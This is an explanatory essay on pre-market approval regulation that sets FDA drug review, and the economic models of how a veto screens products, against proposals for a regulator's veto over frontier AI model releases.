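# Approval Regulation and Frontier AI: The Theory of Pre-Market Approval and the Case For and Against a Veto over Model Releases

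## What approval regulation is and why it is proposed for frontier AI

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a new product before selling it, and a government regulator decides from the results whether to allow the sale. The standard case is medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency and dozens of other national and regional bodies regulate this way. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some technology companies have debated whether a regulator should have a similar power over the most capable AI models.

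### Testing joined to a veto

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under their definition, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. The step is usually the release of a product, but drug agencies can also veto the first dose a firm gives to a person.

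Many other rules that a firm must meet before it can sell don't fit that definition. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an early draft of the same argument, contrasts approval regulation with the fees and forms that many governments require before a business can trade. Paying a fee produces no evidence about the product. Even the FDA relies mainly on inspection, not approval, for most of the food supply.

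A duty to disclose produces evidence but leaves the firm to decide whether to release the product. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, made developers of certain powerful AI models report test results to the government but gave no official the power to stop a release because of them. A conformity check, such as the one the European Union's AI Act prescribes for high-risk uses of AI, determines whether a system meets standards set in advance, but does not require a regulator to judge the fresh evidence on each product. Under liability, the firm alone decides how much to test and when to sell, knowing that a court may later make it pay if someone gets hurt.

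According to Carpenter and Ezell, combining the power to require tests with the power to veto a release strengthens both. The regulator can insist on particular testing methods because the firm needs the results to win approval. The regulator also usually sets a higher bar for release than the firm would set for itself, which gives the firm reason to test more than it otherwise would. Political scientists and economists had already modelled this effect formally. Most of the system's cost therefore comes from the experiments, and little from the decision.

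### How a drug gets approved

The firm applying for approval, called the sponsor, first tests the compound for toxicity in the laboratory and in animals, usually several species, according to the FDA's *Drug Approval Process*. But a 2022 law removed the statutory requirement for animal tests, and the FDA announced in April 2025 that it would start replacing them with computer models and laboratory-grown tissue. Fierce Biotech reported in July 2026 that the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would require the agency to update its regulations to match.

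The sponsor then applies for permission to test the drug on people. Trials may begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. A separate review board must also find that volunteers will know the drug is experimental and that the study minimizes their risk.

Human trials come in three phases, which the federal regulation reproduced in the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* describes:

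- Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers study how the body processes the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises.
- Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients who have the disease. These are mostly controlled studies: some patients get the drug, others get a placebo or a different treatment, and researchers compare the two groups.
- Phase 3 runs from several hundred to several thousand patients and supplies the evidence for weighing benefits against risks and for writing the label.

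After Phase 3, the sponsor submits a new drug application, which contains all the animal and human data, the analysis, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether to accept the file for review. Then a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists reviews it while inspectors visit the factory. A standard review takes about ten months, and the FDA aims to finish a priority review in six. The review ends in an approval letter or a "complete response letter", which lists the deficiencies and recommends ways to fix them, so a refusal is often not final.

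Since 1938, Congress has required proof that a drug is safe before it can be sold. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused deaths and birth defects, it also required proof of effectiveness. All drugs have adverse effects, so *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft FDA guidance, treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions on the label. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

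For decades the FDA interpreted the law as requiring at least two convincing Phase 3 trials, though it made exceptions. Prasad and Makary (2026), writing as FDA officials in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default. Practice had changed well before then. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 onward approvals most often rested on one study. For serious diseases, the agency may also accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as tumour size that stands in for an outcome such as survival. The sponsor must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

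Oversight continues after approval. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected adverse reactions within 15 days of learning of them, and doctors and patients may submit their own reports. The FDA received 1.2 million new reports in 2016. These reports are hard to interpret, because an illness that follows a dose may have nothing to do with the drug, and a count of illnesses means little unless someone knows how many people took the drug. When a real danger emerges, the usual response is a new warning on the label. Sometimes the agency restricts the drug's use, and in rare cases the drug leaves the market.

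This later stage is weaker than the approval stage before it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count by Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg of the follow-up studies that firms had committed to run on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the firms had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments. Sponsors have a much stronger incentive to finish their trials before approval than after it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator with a veto can err by approving a product it should have rejected (a Type I error) or by rejecting or delaying one it should have approved (a Type II error). Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, take these terms from statistics, where a Type I error means rejecting a default assumption that is true. In drug review, the default assumption is that the product is not good enough.

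The debate over whether to require one trial or two shows the trade-off between approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. Prasad and Makary put the chance that an inert substance looks beneficial in a single trial at 250 in 10,000. Requiring success in two independent trials lowers that chance to 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. But if an effective drug has a 90% chance of succeeding in any one trial, it passes both only 81% of the time. The second trial also makes patients wait, possibly for years, and Prasad and Makary cite a cost of $30 million to $150 million for a pivotal study.

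Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, is the usual example of a Type I error. The FDA approved it in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it worldwide in September 2004 after a trial in patients with colon polyps showed twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes found in the control group. The death toll is much less certain than the fact that the drug did harm. Graham (2004), an FDA epidemiologist, gave the Senate two estimates in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*. His team's study, which compared Vioxx users with users of a rival drug, Celebrex, implied nearly 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. The higher risks seen in two Merck trials implied 88,000 to 139,000 cases, of which he thought 30 to 40% were probably fatal. The familiar death toll rests on this larger estimate and the assumed fatality rate, which together give roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths, close to the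 range of 27,000 to 55,000 that Carpenter and Ting report from his memorandum, which they call controversial.

Critics of the FDA have long cited beta-blockers, drugs that reduce the load on the heart, as an example of Type II error because they reached American patients late. William Wardell, a physician, told Congress in 1979 that the late introduction of one of them, alprenolol, had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. The evidence for this claim is thinner than the evidence on Vioxx. Carpenter and Ting find it plausible, but note that it wasn't based on a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no attempt to replicate it. They are equally critical of a rival account by Philip Hilts, which puts the deaths lower and blames the FDA less. The Vioxx and beta-blocker cases show that both types of error happen and can be grave, but neither death estimate is solid enough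 to show which type kills more people.

### Frontier models and how they reach users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models usually cost a lot to develop, have "dual-use" capabilities (a skill that helps a vaccine researcher may also help someone build a weapon), and pose risks to whole systems, such as an economy, as well as to individual users.

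The developer is the company that trains the model. It starts with a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or more of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During pre-training, computers in large data centres adjust these numbers until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. The developer then trains the model further on worked examples, on human or automated ratings of its answers, and on tasks whose results a computer can check. This further training turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks with software tools. Because nobody programs the model's abilities directly, the developer has to find out what they are after training.

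Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. One evaluation might ask the model expert questions about viruses, and another might test whether it breaks into a simulated computer network. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful or unwanted behaviour. Many developers publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests, known risks and safeguards.

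A developer can release a model in several ways. It can offer the model through an app, such as a chatbot, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model on the developer's computers. In both cases the developer keeps the weights and can change or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and no one can recall the copies. Before release, the developer's own staff may already be using the model, which is called internal deployment.

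The developer of a frontier model is like the sponsor of a new drug. Its evaluations correspond to clinical trials, and its system card is the closest equivalent to the sponsor's dossier. However, the developer typically chooses the tests, writes up the results and decides whether to release the model, so the system card is not an application for approval. A release veto would move the release decision to a regulator.

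### The proposal and the dispute over it

The legal writer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, before chatbots made the subject popular. In May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like regime for AI deployed at large scale at a Senate hearing. Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed licensing under the slogan "safe before sale". By 2026, a US executive order had addressed the vetting of models before release.

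Supporters of licensing want developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a frontier model, because some of the harms could be severe and hard to reverse, and because developers know more about their models than outsiders do. Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful but don't reject the idea. They argue that drug regulation works where the regulator can identify the product, measure well-understood risks, verify that the tests took place, and stop firms from evading the rules, and that frontier AI may not yet meet these conditions. They explicitly avoid calling these obstacles permanent.

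Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer oppose government approval altogether and would rely on self-regulation, professional duties of care and lawsuits. Carpenter and Ezell allow that these critics may be right, but point out that medicine already uses such tools alongside approval, so the appeal of these tools does not by itself rule out approval.

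## How a veto makes firms test and reveal: the screening models

A firm usually knows more about its product than a regulator does. The regulator can't close this gap by asking the firm, because a firm with a poor product has an incentive to call it good. Political scientists, economists and statisticians have used game theory to study how a veto affects this problem. In their models, firms facing a veto run tests that they would otherwise skip. Some firms with poor products also don't apply, so the regulator learns something from the fact that a firm has applied. Economists call this sorting of applicants "screening".

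Carpenter and Ting's 2007 model of regulatory error was, to their knowledge, the first formal one in which firms decide whether to apply by anticipating the regulator's response.

### A firm that knows more than its regulator

The model has one firm, one regulator and one product. Neither side knows the product's true quality x, which lies between 0 and 1. If the regulator approves the product, the firm earns x and the regulator gains x − k. Approval therefore benefits the regulator only if quality exceeds the bar k, while the firm earns something from any approval. Without approval, the regulator gets nothing and the firm loses whatever it has spent.

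Both sides describe their uncertainty about x with a Beta distribution, which works like a record of imaginary past trials. A product with θ successes in n trials has an expected quality of θ/n, which is also the probability that its next test succeeds. Each real test adds one to n, and each success adds one to θ. A strong firm starts with θ = m and a weak firm with θ = m − 1. The firm knows which kind it is, but the regulator knows only the probability p that a firm is strong.

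The firm can run up to two tests, each costing c_e and producing a public pass or fail result. Before each test and after the last, it can withdraw or apply for approval at a cost of c_s.

The values m = 3, n = 8, k = 0.39, p = 0.3, c_e = 0.005 and c_s = 0.2 are made up but meet all the model's conditions. With them, the expected quality of each kind of product depends on its test record as follows.

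| | Untested | One success | One success, one failure | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong firm | 0.375 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| Weak firm | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.400 |

No untested product meets the threshold of 0.39, and untested products average 0.2875. A strong firm's product needs one success to meet it, and a weak firm's needs two.

Without a regulator, a firm in this model would sell immediately, since it earns a positive x whatever the product's quality and a test could only cost it money. With the veto, an untested product has no chance of approval, so every firm runs at least one test, and the average in the equilibrium described below is about 1.3. The real increase would be smaller, because real firms also test to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. But the direction of the effect depends only on the regulator's standard being higher than the firm's. Carpenter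 and Ting note that a regulator with a lower standard than the firm's would not need hurdles at all.

### Why strong firms apply early and the regulator sometimes says no

If the regulator approved every product that passed its first test, weak firms would all apply too, and the applicants' average quality would be 0.377, just under the bar. If only strong firms applied, the average would be 0.444 and the regulator would want to approve everything, which would bring the weak firms back in, so neither pattern can last.

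The regulator can solve this by rejecting some of these applications, at a rate that leaves weak firms indifferent between applying now and testing again. In this case the rate is 21.5%. A weak firm that applies now expects 0.785 × 0.333 − 0.2, or about 0.062. If it tests again, it has a one-in-three chance of a second success, which brings certain approval and a net gain of 0.4 − 0.2. After paying 0.005 for the test, it also expects about 0.062. Strong firms all apply now, because they expect 0.149 from applying and 0.128 from waiting.

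About 62% of weak firms with one success also apply, which lowers the applicants' average to exactly 0.39. At that average, the regulator gains nothing on average from approving, so it is willing to approve some applicants and reject others. Real drug agencies don't reject at random, so the rejection rate is easier to understand as a firm's uncertainty about how reviewers will judge a borderline file.

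Firms whose first test fails can't apply yet. All the strong ones test again, and so do about 6% of the weak ones. The full set of outcomes looks like this, with each error given as a share of the applications with that record:

| Test record | Who applies | Rejected | Wrong approvals (Type I) | Wrong rejections (Type II) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success | All strong firms, 62% of weak ones | 21.5% | 38% | 11% |
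| Failure, then success | All strong firms and the few weak ones that kept testing | 26% | 7% | 23% |
| Two successes | Weak firms that chose to test again | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An approval counts as wrong here if the product's expected quality, given what the firm knows, is below the bar, even if its true quality turns out to be high.

In these models, strong firms tend to apply soonest and so spend less, while weak firms have to keep testing to build a record worth submitting. In most signalling models, by contrast, the best types spend the most to prove themselves. The regulator still makes errors because it can't see which firms are strong. It would make none if it knew this and could run the tests itself.

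The veto still leads firms to drop many products before the regulator decides anything. Here the regulator approves 79% of applications, but only 25% of the products that firms began to test. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that a regulator is a rubber stamp. But products approved after a single success average exactly 0.39, so the regulator is no better off than if it had rejected them all. Its small net gain comes entirely from the weak firms that passed twice.

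With the same numbers, there is also a different equilibrium, in which the regulator refuses every application made after only one test, so all firms whose first test succeeds run a second. Strong firms that could have earned approval after one test then lose time on another. This delay affects about 11% of all products. The model does not determine which equilibrium will occur.

### What the costs of testing and applying do

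In the model, a cheaper application process lets fewer bad products through. If the cost of applying drops from 0.2 to 0.15, a weak firm with one success has more reason to apply, so the regulator has to reject more often to deter it. The rejection rate rises from 21.5% to 31.5%. Wrong approvals fall from 38% to 34% of applications, and wrong rejections rise from 11% to 16%.

The effect of testing costs on wrong approvals depends on how long development lasts. After a short development, cheap tests lead to more wrong approvals because weak firms are more willing to test again, so the regulator needs fewer rejections to keep them from applying. After a long development, expensive tests lead to more wrong approvals. A firm that has kept paying for them shows confidence in its product, so the regulator approves more readily.

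Large, experienced drug companies probably run trials more cheaply than small ones. So Carpenter and Ting predicted that, among larger firms, the more experienced ones would have more drugs wrongly approved when development was short and fewer when it was long. They expected size to have no effect among small firms.

### The test on FDA approvals

Carpenter and Ting's data came from a database of 32,216 compounds. Of the 16,723 with reliable records of human testing, firms had submitted 2,789 to the FDA, about one in six. They had abandoned the others or left their development unresolved.

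Nobody can observe a wrong approval directly, so the study used stand-ins. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, it counted the lines of text that Congress's audit office (then the General Accounting Office) had devoted to serious changes in each drug's label after approval. Half of the drugs had at least one such change. For 1,071 drugs approved from 1984 onwards, it recorded whether the drug later left the market in at least one other highly developed country (6.1% did) and whether it had failed to enter five or more such markets (2.9%). The study measured a firm's size and experience by the number of experimental drugs it had previously developed.

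The more surprising half of the prediction held up better. Among larger firms with long development times, more experience went with fewer apparent errors in both samples. In the later sample, a one-standard-deviation increase in (logged) experience went with a drop of 9 percentage points in foreign withdrawals, but in the earlier one the difference was only about half a line of label text or less. For short development times, the predicted increase in errors was statistically significant only in a subsample of 18 drugs. Among small firms the study found no clear effect, as predicted, but the samples were small, so this is weak support for the prediction.

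The study also looked at the cost of applying. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA a fee with each application, and the agency uses the money to hire reviewers. The fee was $573,500 in 2004, far less than the $10 million that the FDA estimated a company earned on average from each extra month on the market. So by speeding up review, the law made applying cheaper overall. Shorter expected review times were associated with fewer apparent errors, as the model implies and contrary to what many critics of the law feared. But the result was significant only when the study measured error by a drug's failure to enter foreign markets, and firms may stay out of a country for commercial reasons. Other changes after 1992, such as better ways to detect a drug's dangers before approval, could also explain the result.

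These are correlations in observational data, split at cut-offs that the researchers chose (they tried several). The study doesn't test the predictions about wrong rejections, because there is little record of drugs that every regulator wrongly refuses. Every drug in both samples had faced a veto, so the data can't show how much firms would have tested without one. The study gives modest support to a subtle prediction about firm size. The more basic claim, that a veto produces evidence, rests on the model's logic and on the fact that drug firms visibly design their research around what the FDA demands.

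### When a useless product is worth testing

Statisticians have since asked a simpler question: would a firm that knows its product is useless pay for a trial anyway, in the hope of passing by luck? In the model of Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, it would do so whenever

chance of a false pass × profit if approved > cost of the trial.

In their example, the trial costs $10 million, a useless drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one passes 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a useless drug has an expected return of $5 million, half the cost of the trial, so the firm doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the expected return is $50 million and the firm runs the trial. If there are also 20 useless candidates for each effective one, 56% of approved drugs are useless, even though the regulator still applies the same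 5% test. Cutting a useless drug's chance of passing to 0.5% would make its trial unprofitable again.

A statistical threshold affects which products firms submit, as well as which ones the regulator approves. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who doesn't know the mix of good and bad products, and wants to avoid the worst outcome, should use only rules under which firms can't expect to profit from a useless product. Under any other rule, the harm from a large enough number of useless products would outweigh the benefit from the good ones.

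They then apply the inequality to three simplified versions of FDA practice, assuming the final trials cost $50 million in total. The table gives the firm's expected gain or loss from testing a placebo. The last column shows the profit above which bluffing pays, which is the trial cost divided by the false-pass chance.

| Protocol | False-pass chance | $1 billion profit | $10 billion profit | $100 billion profit | Break-even profit |
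|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million | $80 billion |
| Success in one trial at a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | about 0 | +$450 million | $10 billion |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion | about $1 billion |

The loosest protocol is less strict than normal FDA practice, but it has a precedent. The agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

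The inequality also applies to the FDA's new default of one trial plus confirmatory evidence. With a single trial's 2.5% chance of a false pass and a cost of $50 million, bluffing would pay off once the profit from approval exceeded $2 billion, compared with $80 billion under the two-trial rule. The confirmatory evidence should lower the chance of a false pass and raise the break-even profit, but by how much depends on how demanding the evidence requirement is.

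Real companies probably bluff less than the table suggests. Bates and colleagues leave out lawsuits, reputational damage, and insurers who won't pay much for a drug with marginal evidence. Their $50 million figure is also near the low end of published estimates, which exceed $300 million at the high end. They chose it because a bluffer would pick small, cheap trials. An earlier analysis by the economist Aleksey Tetenov concluded that even a 15% chance of a false pass would deter bluffing for an average drug. The two analyses disagree mostly over whether to plan for the average drug or for an unusually profitable one with unusually cheap trials.

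Bates and colleagues also propose a form of approval in which a licence caps the firm's profit and stronger evidence raises the cap. The cap is based on an e-value, which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines as a non-negative statistic that averages at most one when the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the product is useless. If the cap equals the trial's cost multiplied by an e-value, a useless product earns back at most its trial cost on average. A firm free to choose among such licences would pick an all-or-nothing test that a useless product has a chance of passing equal to the trial's cost divided by the profit at stake. With a $50 million trial, that chance would be 0.5% for a drug worth $10 billion in profit and 5% for one worth $1 billion. The FDA has no such power over profits, so the scheme is more a benchmark than a description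 of how drugs are approved.

### Firms that are unsure, cautious or able to stop early

A company seldom knows that its drug is useless. More often it has a hunch. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, show that a firm's willingness to pay for a trial puts a limit on how pessimistic the hunch can be. For a firm that cares only about expected profit, the highest possible probability of uselessness is

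(1 − cost/profit) / (1 − false-pass chance).

With a $200 million trial, a 0.5% false-pass chance and a $1 billion profit, this comes to about 80%. A more pessimistic firm would not run the trial. Large profits weaken screening even when the test is strict. With a $25 billion profit, the figure rises to 99.7%, so the regulator learns almost nothing from the firm's decision to enter.

Screening works better when firms are risk-averse. For a $25 billion drug and a 0.5% test, Shi and colleagues calculate that at most 38.8% of approvals would be false if firms were indifferent to risk, and at most 22.9% if they were highly averse to it. These are upper bounds for the worst possible mix of firms, not estimates. Shi and colleagues also assume that a useless drug would earn $800 million on average once approved.

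Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also let firms choose the size of their trials. They find a critical threshold at which no firm with an ineffective product wants to run a trial. Making the test stricter than that can't reduce false approvals, which are already at zero, and it deters firms with effective products that would earn too little to justify the trial. Drugs for rare diseases are an obvious example. Using rough public figures on costs and revenues, they estimate that the standard 5% threshold is close to the critical one for a drug with median revenue in its category.

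A regulator that studies only its own files could miss these lost products. Hossain and colleagues show that an easier test can raise the failure rate among effective products that enter, because marginal ones now enter too. The regulator would see this higher failure rate even though the easier test loses fewer effective products overall.

Drug trials also run for years, and a firm may want to check the early results and stop when they look good. With ordinary statistical tests, repeated checks raise the chance that a useless product will pass. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) gives rules under which a firm can't expect to profit from a useless product, no matter when it stops the trial.

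In one version, the regulator allows payments to the firm at milestones as evidence accumulates. If the product is useless, the chance that the accumulated evidence, measured as an e-value, ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. A payment of r at that level is therefore worth at most r/a in expectation to a firm with a useless product, and the regulator can keep the sum of these expected payments to no more than the firm paid to enter. Say the entry cost is $50 million. The regulator could then allow $500 million of sales profit when the evidence first reaches 20 and another $2.5 billion when it reaches 100, since each milestone adds at most $25 million to the expected total. A staged release of an AI model, first to a few users and then to more, would have a similar structure.

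### The inequality applied to a model release

Suppose a developer has trained a model and privately suspects that it fails the regulator's safety standard. In this invented example, the required evaluations cost $20 million and have a 10% chance of missing the problem, and release would bring a profit of $2 billion. Applying is then worth $200 million on average and costs $20 million, so the developer applies. The cost of training doesn't affect the decision, because that money is already spent.

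To deter this developer, the regulator would have to bring the false-pass chance below 1%, require evaluations that cost more than $200 million, or make failure itself expensive. If a failed application cost the developer $200 million in delay and lost customers, the gamble would just break even, because the $20 million evaluation cost plus 90% of $200 million equals the expected gain of $200 million. When evaluations are cheap relative to the profit from release, their cost screens out very few developers, so the regulator has to rely on the evaluations' accuracy or on the consequences of failing.

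The analogy is weakest in what counts as a bad product. In the drug models, a bad product is useless. Carpenter and Ting also assume that the firm's earnings rise with quality, so the firm and the regulator both want better drugs and disagree only about how high the approval standard should be. A dangerous AI model may be extremely useful and sell very well, while harming people who never bought it. Its developer then has less reason to hold it back than a drug company has to drop a drug that doesn't work. The chance that a bad product passes testing is also harder to estimate for AI, since a randomized trial has a known error rate and most AI evaluations don't.

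### A good name with the regulator

Both models end after one product, but most drug companies expect to submit more. This gives them a reason to be honest that neither model includes, because reviewers who catch a company hiding a bad result may distrust everything it submits afterwards. The expected loss on future applications is therefore added to the cost side of the inequality. In the table above, a firm with a useless $10 billion drug gains $444 million on average by bluffing under the loosest protocol. It would hold back only if the expected damage to its later products exceeded that sum.

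The incentive should be strong for a large company with many products in development and weak for a start-up with only one, or for any company close to bankruptcy. The FDA data fit this explanation too. That study measures firm size by the number of drugs a firm has already developed, which probably also tracks how many it expects to submit in future. Fewer errors among experienced firms could therefore come from cheap trials, concern for reputation, or skill. A frontier developer that releases a new model every few months would depend on the regulator's trust in much the same way, unless it believed that one release could win the whole market.

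### Drug law as a way to produce knowledge

Several legal scholars have reached a similar view of drug regulation without the game theory. Rebecca Eisenberg treats the FDA's testing requirements as part of innovation policy, because reliable information about what a drug does is itself a valuable product. Left alone, a company would produce too little of it, because bad results hurt its sales and competitors with similar drugs can benefit from good results without paying for them. Ariel Katz argues that regulation can encourage innovation as well as slow it down. Buyers can't tell good drugs from bad, so without a trusted check, makers of good drugs can't charge enough to recover their research costs. Amy Kapczynski similarly emphasizes the FDA's role in generating and validating the knowledge that the rest of the health system relies on.

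On this account, part of what companies spend on trials pays for evidence that doctors, insurers and other researchers later use. A count of the dangerous products a regulator has blocked therefore misses much of what the veto achieves, though some required trials may still not be worth their cost.

### The regulator has to see every test

All of this depends on the assumption in Carpenter and Ting's model that every test result is public. If a firm in the worked case could hide a failure and test again, a weak firm's chance of having one success to show would rise from 25% to 42%. The regulator would take the product's expected quality to be 0.333 when it was really 0.30. Once the regulator realized that firms could hide failures, it would have to discount every success, including those of strong firms that had passed the first time.

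The deterrence inequality fails in the same way. A useless product might have a 5% chance of passing each independent test. If the firm can run 14 tests in private and submit the best result, the chance of a false pass rises about ten times, to 51%, even though the official threshold hasn't changed.

Drug law limits this by requiring a sponsor to get permission before human trials and to submit the full data afterwards. Human trials are also hard to hide, since they involve hospitals, doctors and hundreds of patients. An AI developer, however, can run an evaluation on its own computers in an afternoon and tell nobody. A release veto would therefore need similar rules, such as a duty to register evaluations in advance or to hand over every result, before it could screen models as these theories describe.

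## How strict the gate should be, and when another rule does better

A regulator that can require firms to test their products also has to decide how much testing is enough. A stricter standard keeps out more harmful products, but one that is too strict makes firms drop good ones. Economists have studied where to set the standard and when recalls, lawsuits or taxes would do better than a veto.

### Three ways to divide the power

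*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research and a regulator that decides on approval. The product is either good or bad, and neither side knows which. Research results are public, and both sides use them to update their "belief", the probability that the product is good. The firm earns the same from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The firm can stop its research at any time.

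They compare three arrangements, each of which roughly matches a period in American drug regulation:

- The firm makes one take-it-or-leave-it request. The regulator can refuse but can't ask for more research. The American Medical Association's drug council, founded in 1905, worked like this.
- Neither side commits to anything. The regulator can keep sending the firm back for more evidence, as the FDA could after 1938.
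- The regulator commits to a standard before the research starts, as the FDA has done, more or less, since 1962.

Suppose half of all products are good, and approving a good one is worth 1 to the regulator while approving a bad one is worth −9. If the regulator believes a product is good with probability q, the expected value of approving it is q − 9(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 0.9.

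If research is free and the firm gets one request, it stops testing as soon as the belief reaches 0.9, since further results could only hurt its case. After bad results it carries on. Every good product eventually passes, and so does a share of the bad ones equal to

[0.5 / (1 − 0.5)] × [(1 − 0.9) / 0.9] = 11%.

One approved product in ten is then bad. The loss from that one cancels the gain from the other nine, so the regulator does no better than by rejecting everything. A regulator that commits to a standard can instead demand complete proof. Because research is free, the firm has no reason to give up, so all good products pass and all bad ones fail. If approval is worth 2 to the firm, the firm and the regulator together gain 1.5 per product under the committed regulator and 1.11 when the firm controls the research.

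### What happens when research costs money

Because the firm pays for the research, the regulator asks for more evidence than it would if it shared the cost. A higher standard makes approval take longer and cost more, so the firm gives up sooner after bad results, and some of the products it abandons are good.

The problem is worst when the regulator can't commit to a standard. Once a firm has met the standard it expected, it can't recover what it has spent, so the regulator has little reason not to ask for one more study. Because firms foresee this, a regulator that can bind itself promises a lower standard than it would later like to apply. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides gain from the promise.

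The table shows solutions to their model for the same payoffs with costly research. The research cost is set so that the firm spends an average of about 0.45 per product when it controls the process, and delay itself carries no penalty.

| | Belief needed for approval | Firm gives up at | Good products lost | Bad products approved | Joint gain per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request by the firm | 0.90 | 0.30 | 40% | 7% | 0.21 |
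| Regulator commits in advance | 0.95 | 0.39 | 62% | 2% | 0.16 |
| Neither commits | close to 1 | the start | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The ranking has reversed, because the committed regulator approves fewer bad products but loses many more good ones. Someone who weighed both sides' gains against the cost of research would set the standard at about 0.91, very close to the standard that results when the firm is in control.

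Delay also favors firm control, because patients wait for good drugs while the firm gathers more proof. Henry and Ottaviani show that firm control does better whenever research is expensive enough. If people value the present enough more than the future, it does better even when research is free.

This argument against a gate is weaker than it may seem. Even under "firm control", somebody looks at public evidence and can refuse. The regulator only lacks the power to demand more evidence. The reversal also depends on counting the firm's profit as a gain to society. If approval is worth 1 to the firm instead of 2, and research costs half as much, everyone behaves as before, but the committed regulator does better, with 0.13 against 0.11.

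### A standard that bends

Under a fixed standard, the firm gives up when the regulator would still like more research, even though the firm would continue if approval were a little easier. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, derives the best rule for a regulator that can adjust its standard as results arrive.

The standard is fixed at first. If the evidence gets so bad that the firm is about to quit, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the firm going. The standard never rises again, and it falls further only when the evidence reaches a new low. With the numbers above, a standard of 0.95 would start to fall once the belief dropped to 0.39. It would be 0.94 at a belief of 0.365 and 0.90 at a belief of 0.30. At that point the regulator would gain nothing more by keeping the firm going and would let it quit.

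So the products that came closest to failure face the lowest bar, and wrong approvals are more common after longer trials. A regulator that openly lowered the bar this way would probably be accused of caving in to industry, even though promising to do so helps it get evidence it would otherwise never see.

McClellan also finds a use for fast tracks when the firm privately knows how promising its product is. An optimistic firm can choose a low initial standard that jumps up if the evidence falls to a set level. A firm that exaggerates its confidence is more likely to see its evidence fall that far, so the fast track appeals mainly to truly confident firms.

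Both rules require the regulator to keep its promises and see every result. Because the standard never falls below the regulator's own cutoff (0.9 here), Henry and Ottaviani's reversal still holds, and the firm-controlled arrangement does better when research is expensive enough.

### Confidence among buyers

These calculations leave out what the evidence is worth to buyers. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) adds a market to Carpenter and Ting's approval game. Many consumers choose among the approved products, learn from using them, and switch when something else looks better.

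Because the veto leads to more testing, consumers start with less uncertainty about each product. In the model, they then buy more and switch more readily to better products. This happens even if approval hardly improves average quality, and even if consumers don't mind risk for its own sake. A restriction on entry can therefore increase consumption, although economists usually criticize such restrictions for reducing it.

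Carpenter and colleagues wrote after the 2008 financial crisis, when Elizabeth Warren was proposing a safety commission for mortgages and credit cards. Their model covers one firm at a time and leaves out some costs of approval, and they say it is not by itself a reason to create an FDA for finance. The effect should also be smaller for products whose faults show quickly, such as a chatbot that writes poor emails, because a buyer who can drop a bad product after a day loses little by trying it. A hospital that builds its records system around an AI model has much more to gain from evidence gathered in advance.

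### Adding recalls and lawsuits

Henry and Ottaviani treat approval as final. In practice, regulators can withdraw a product, and people it injures can sue. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) extends the model to a second stage, in which evidence keeps arriving after release and the product stays on sale until someone withdraws it.

A hypothetical product brings society a benefit of 10 a year if it is good and a loss of 10 a year if it is bad. The firm earns the same in both cases, so without rules it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

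If the firm captures the whole benefit of a good product, it earns 10. If a court then charges it 20 for each year that a bad product is on the market, the firm's payoffs match society's, +10 for a good product and −10 for a bad one. The firm does the right amount of research and releases and withdraws the product at the right times, so a gate adds nothing to liability.

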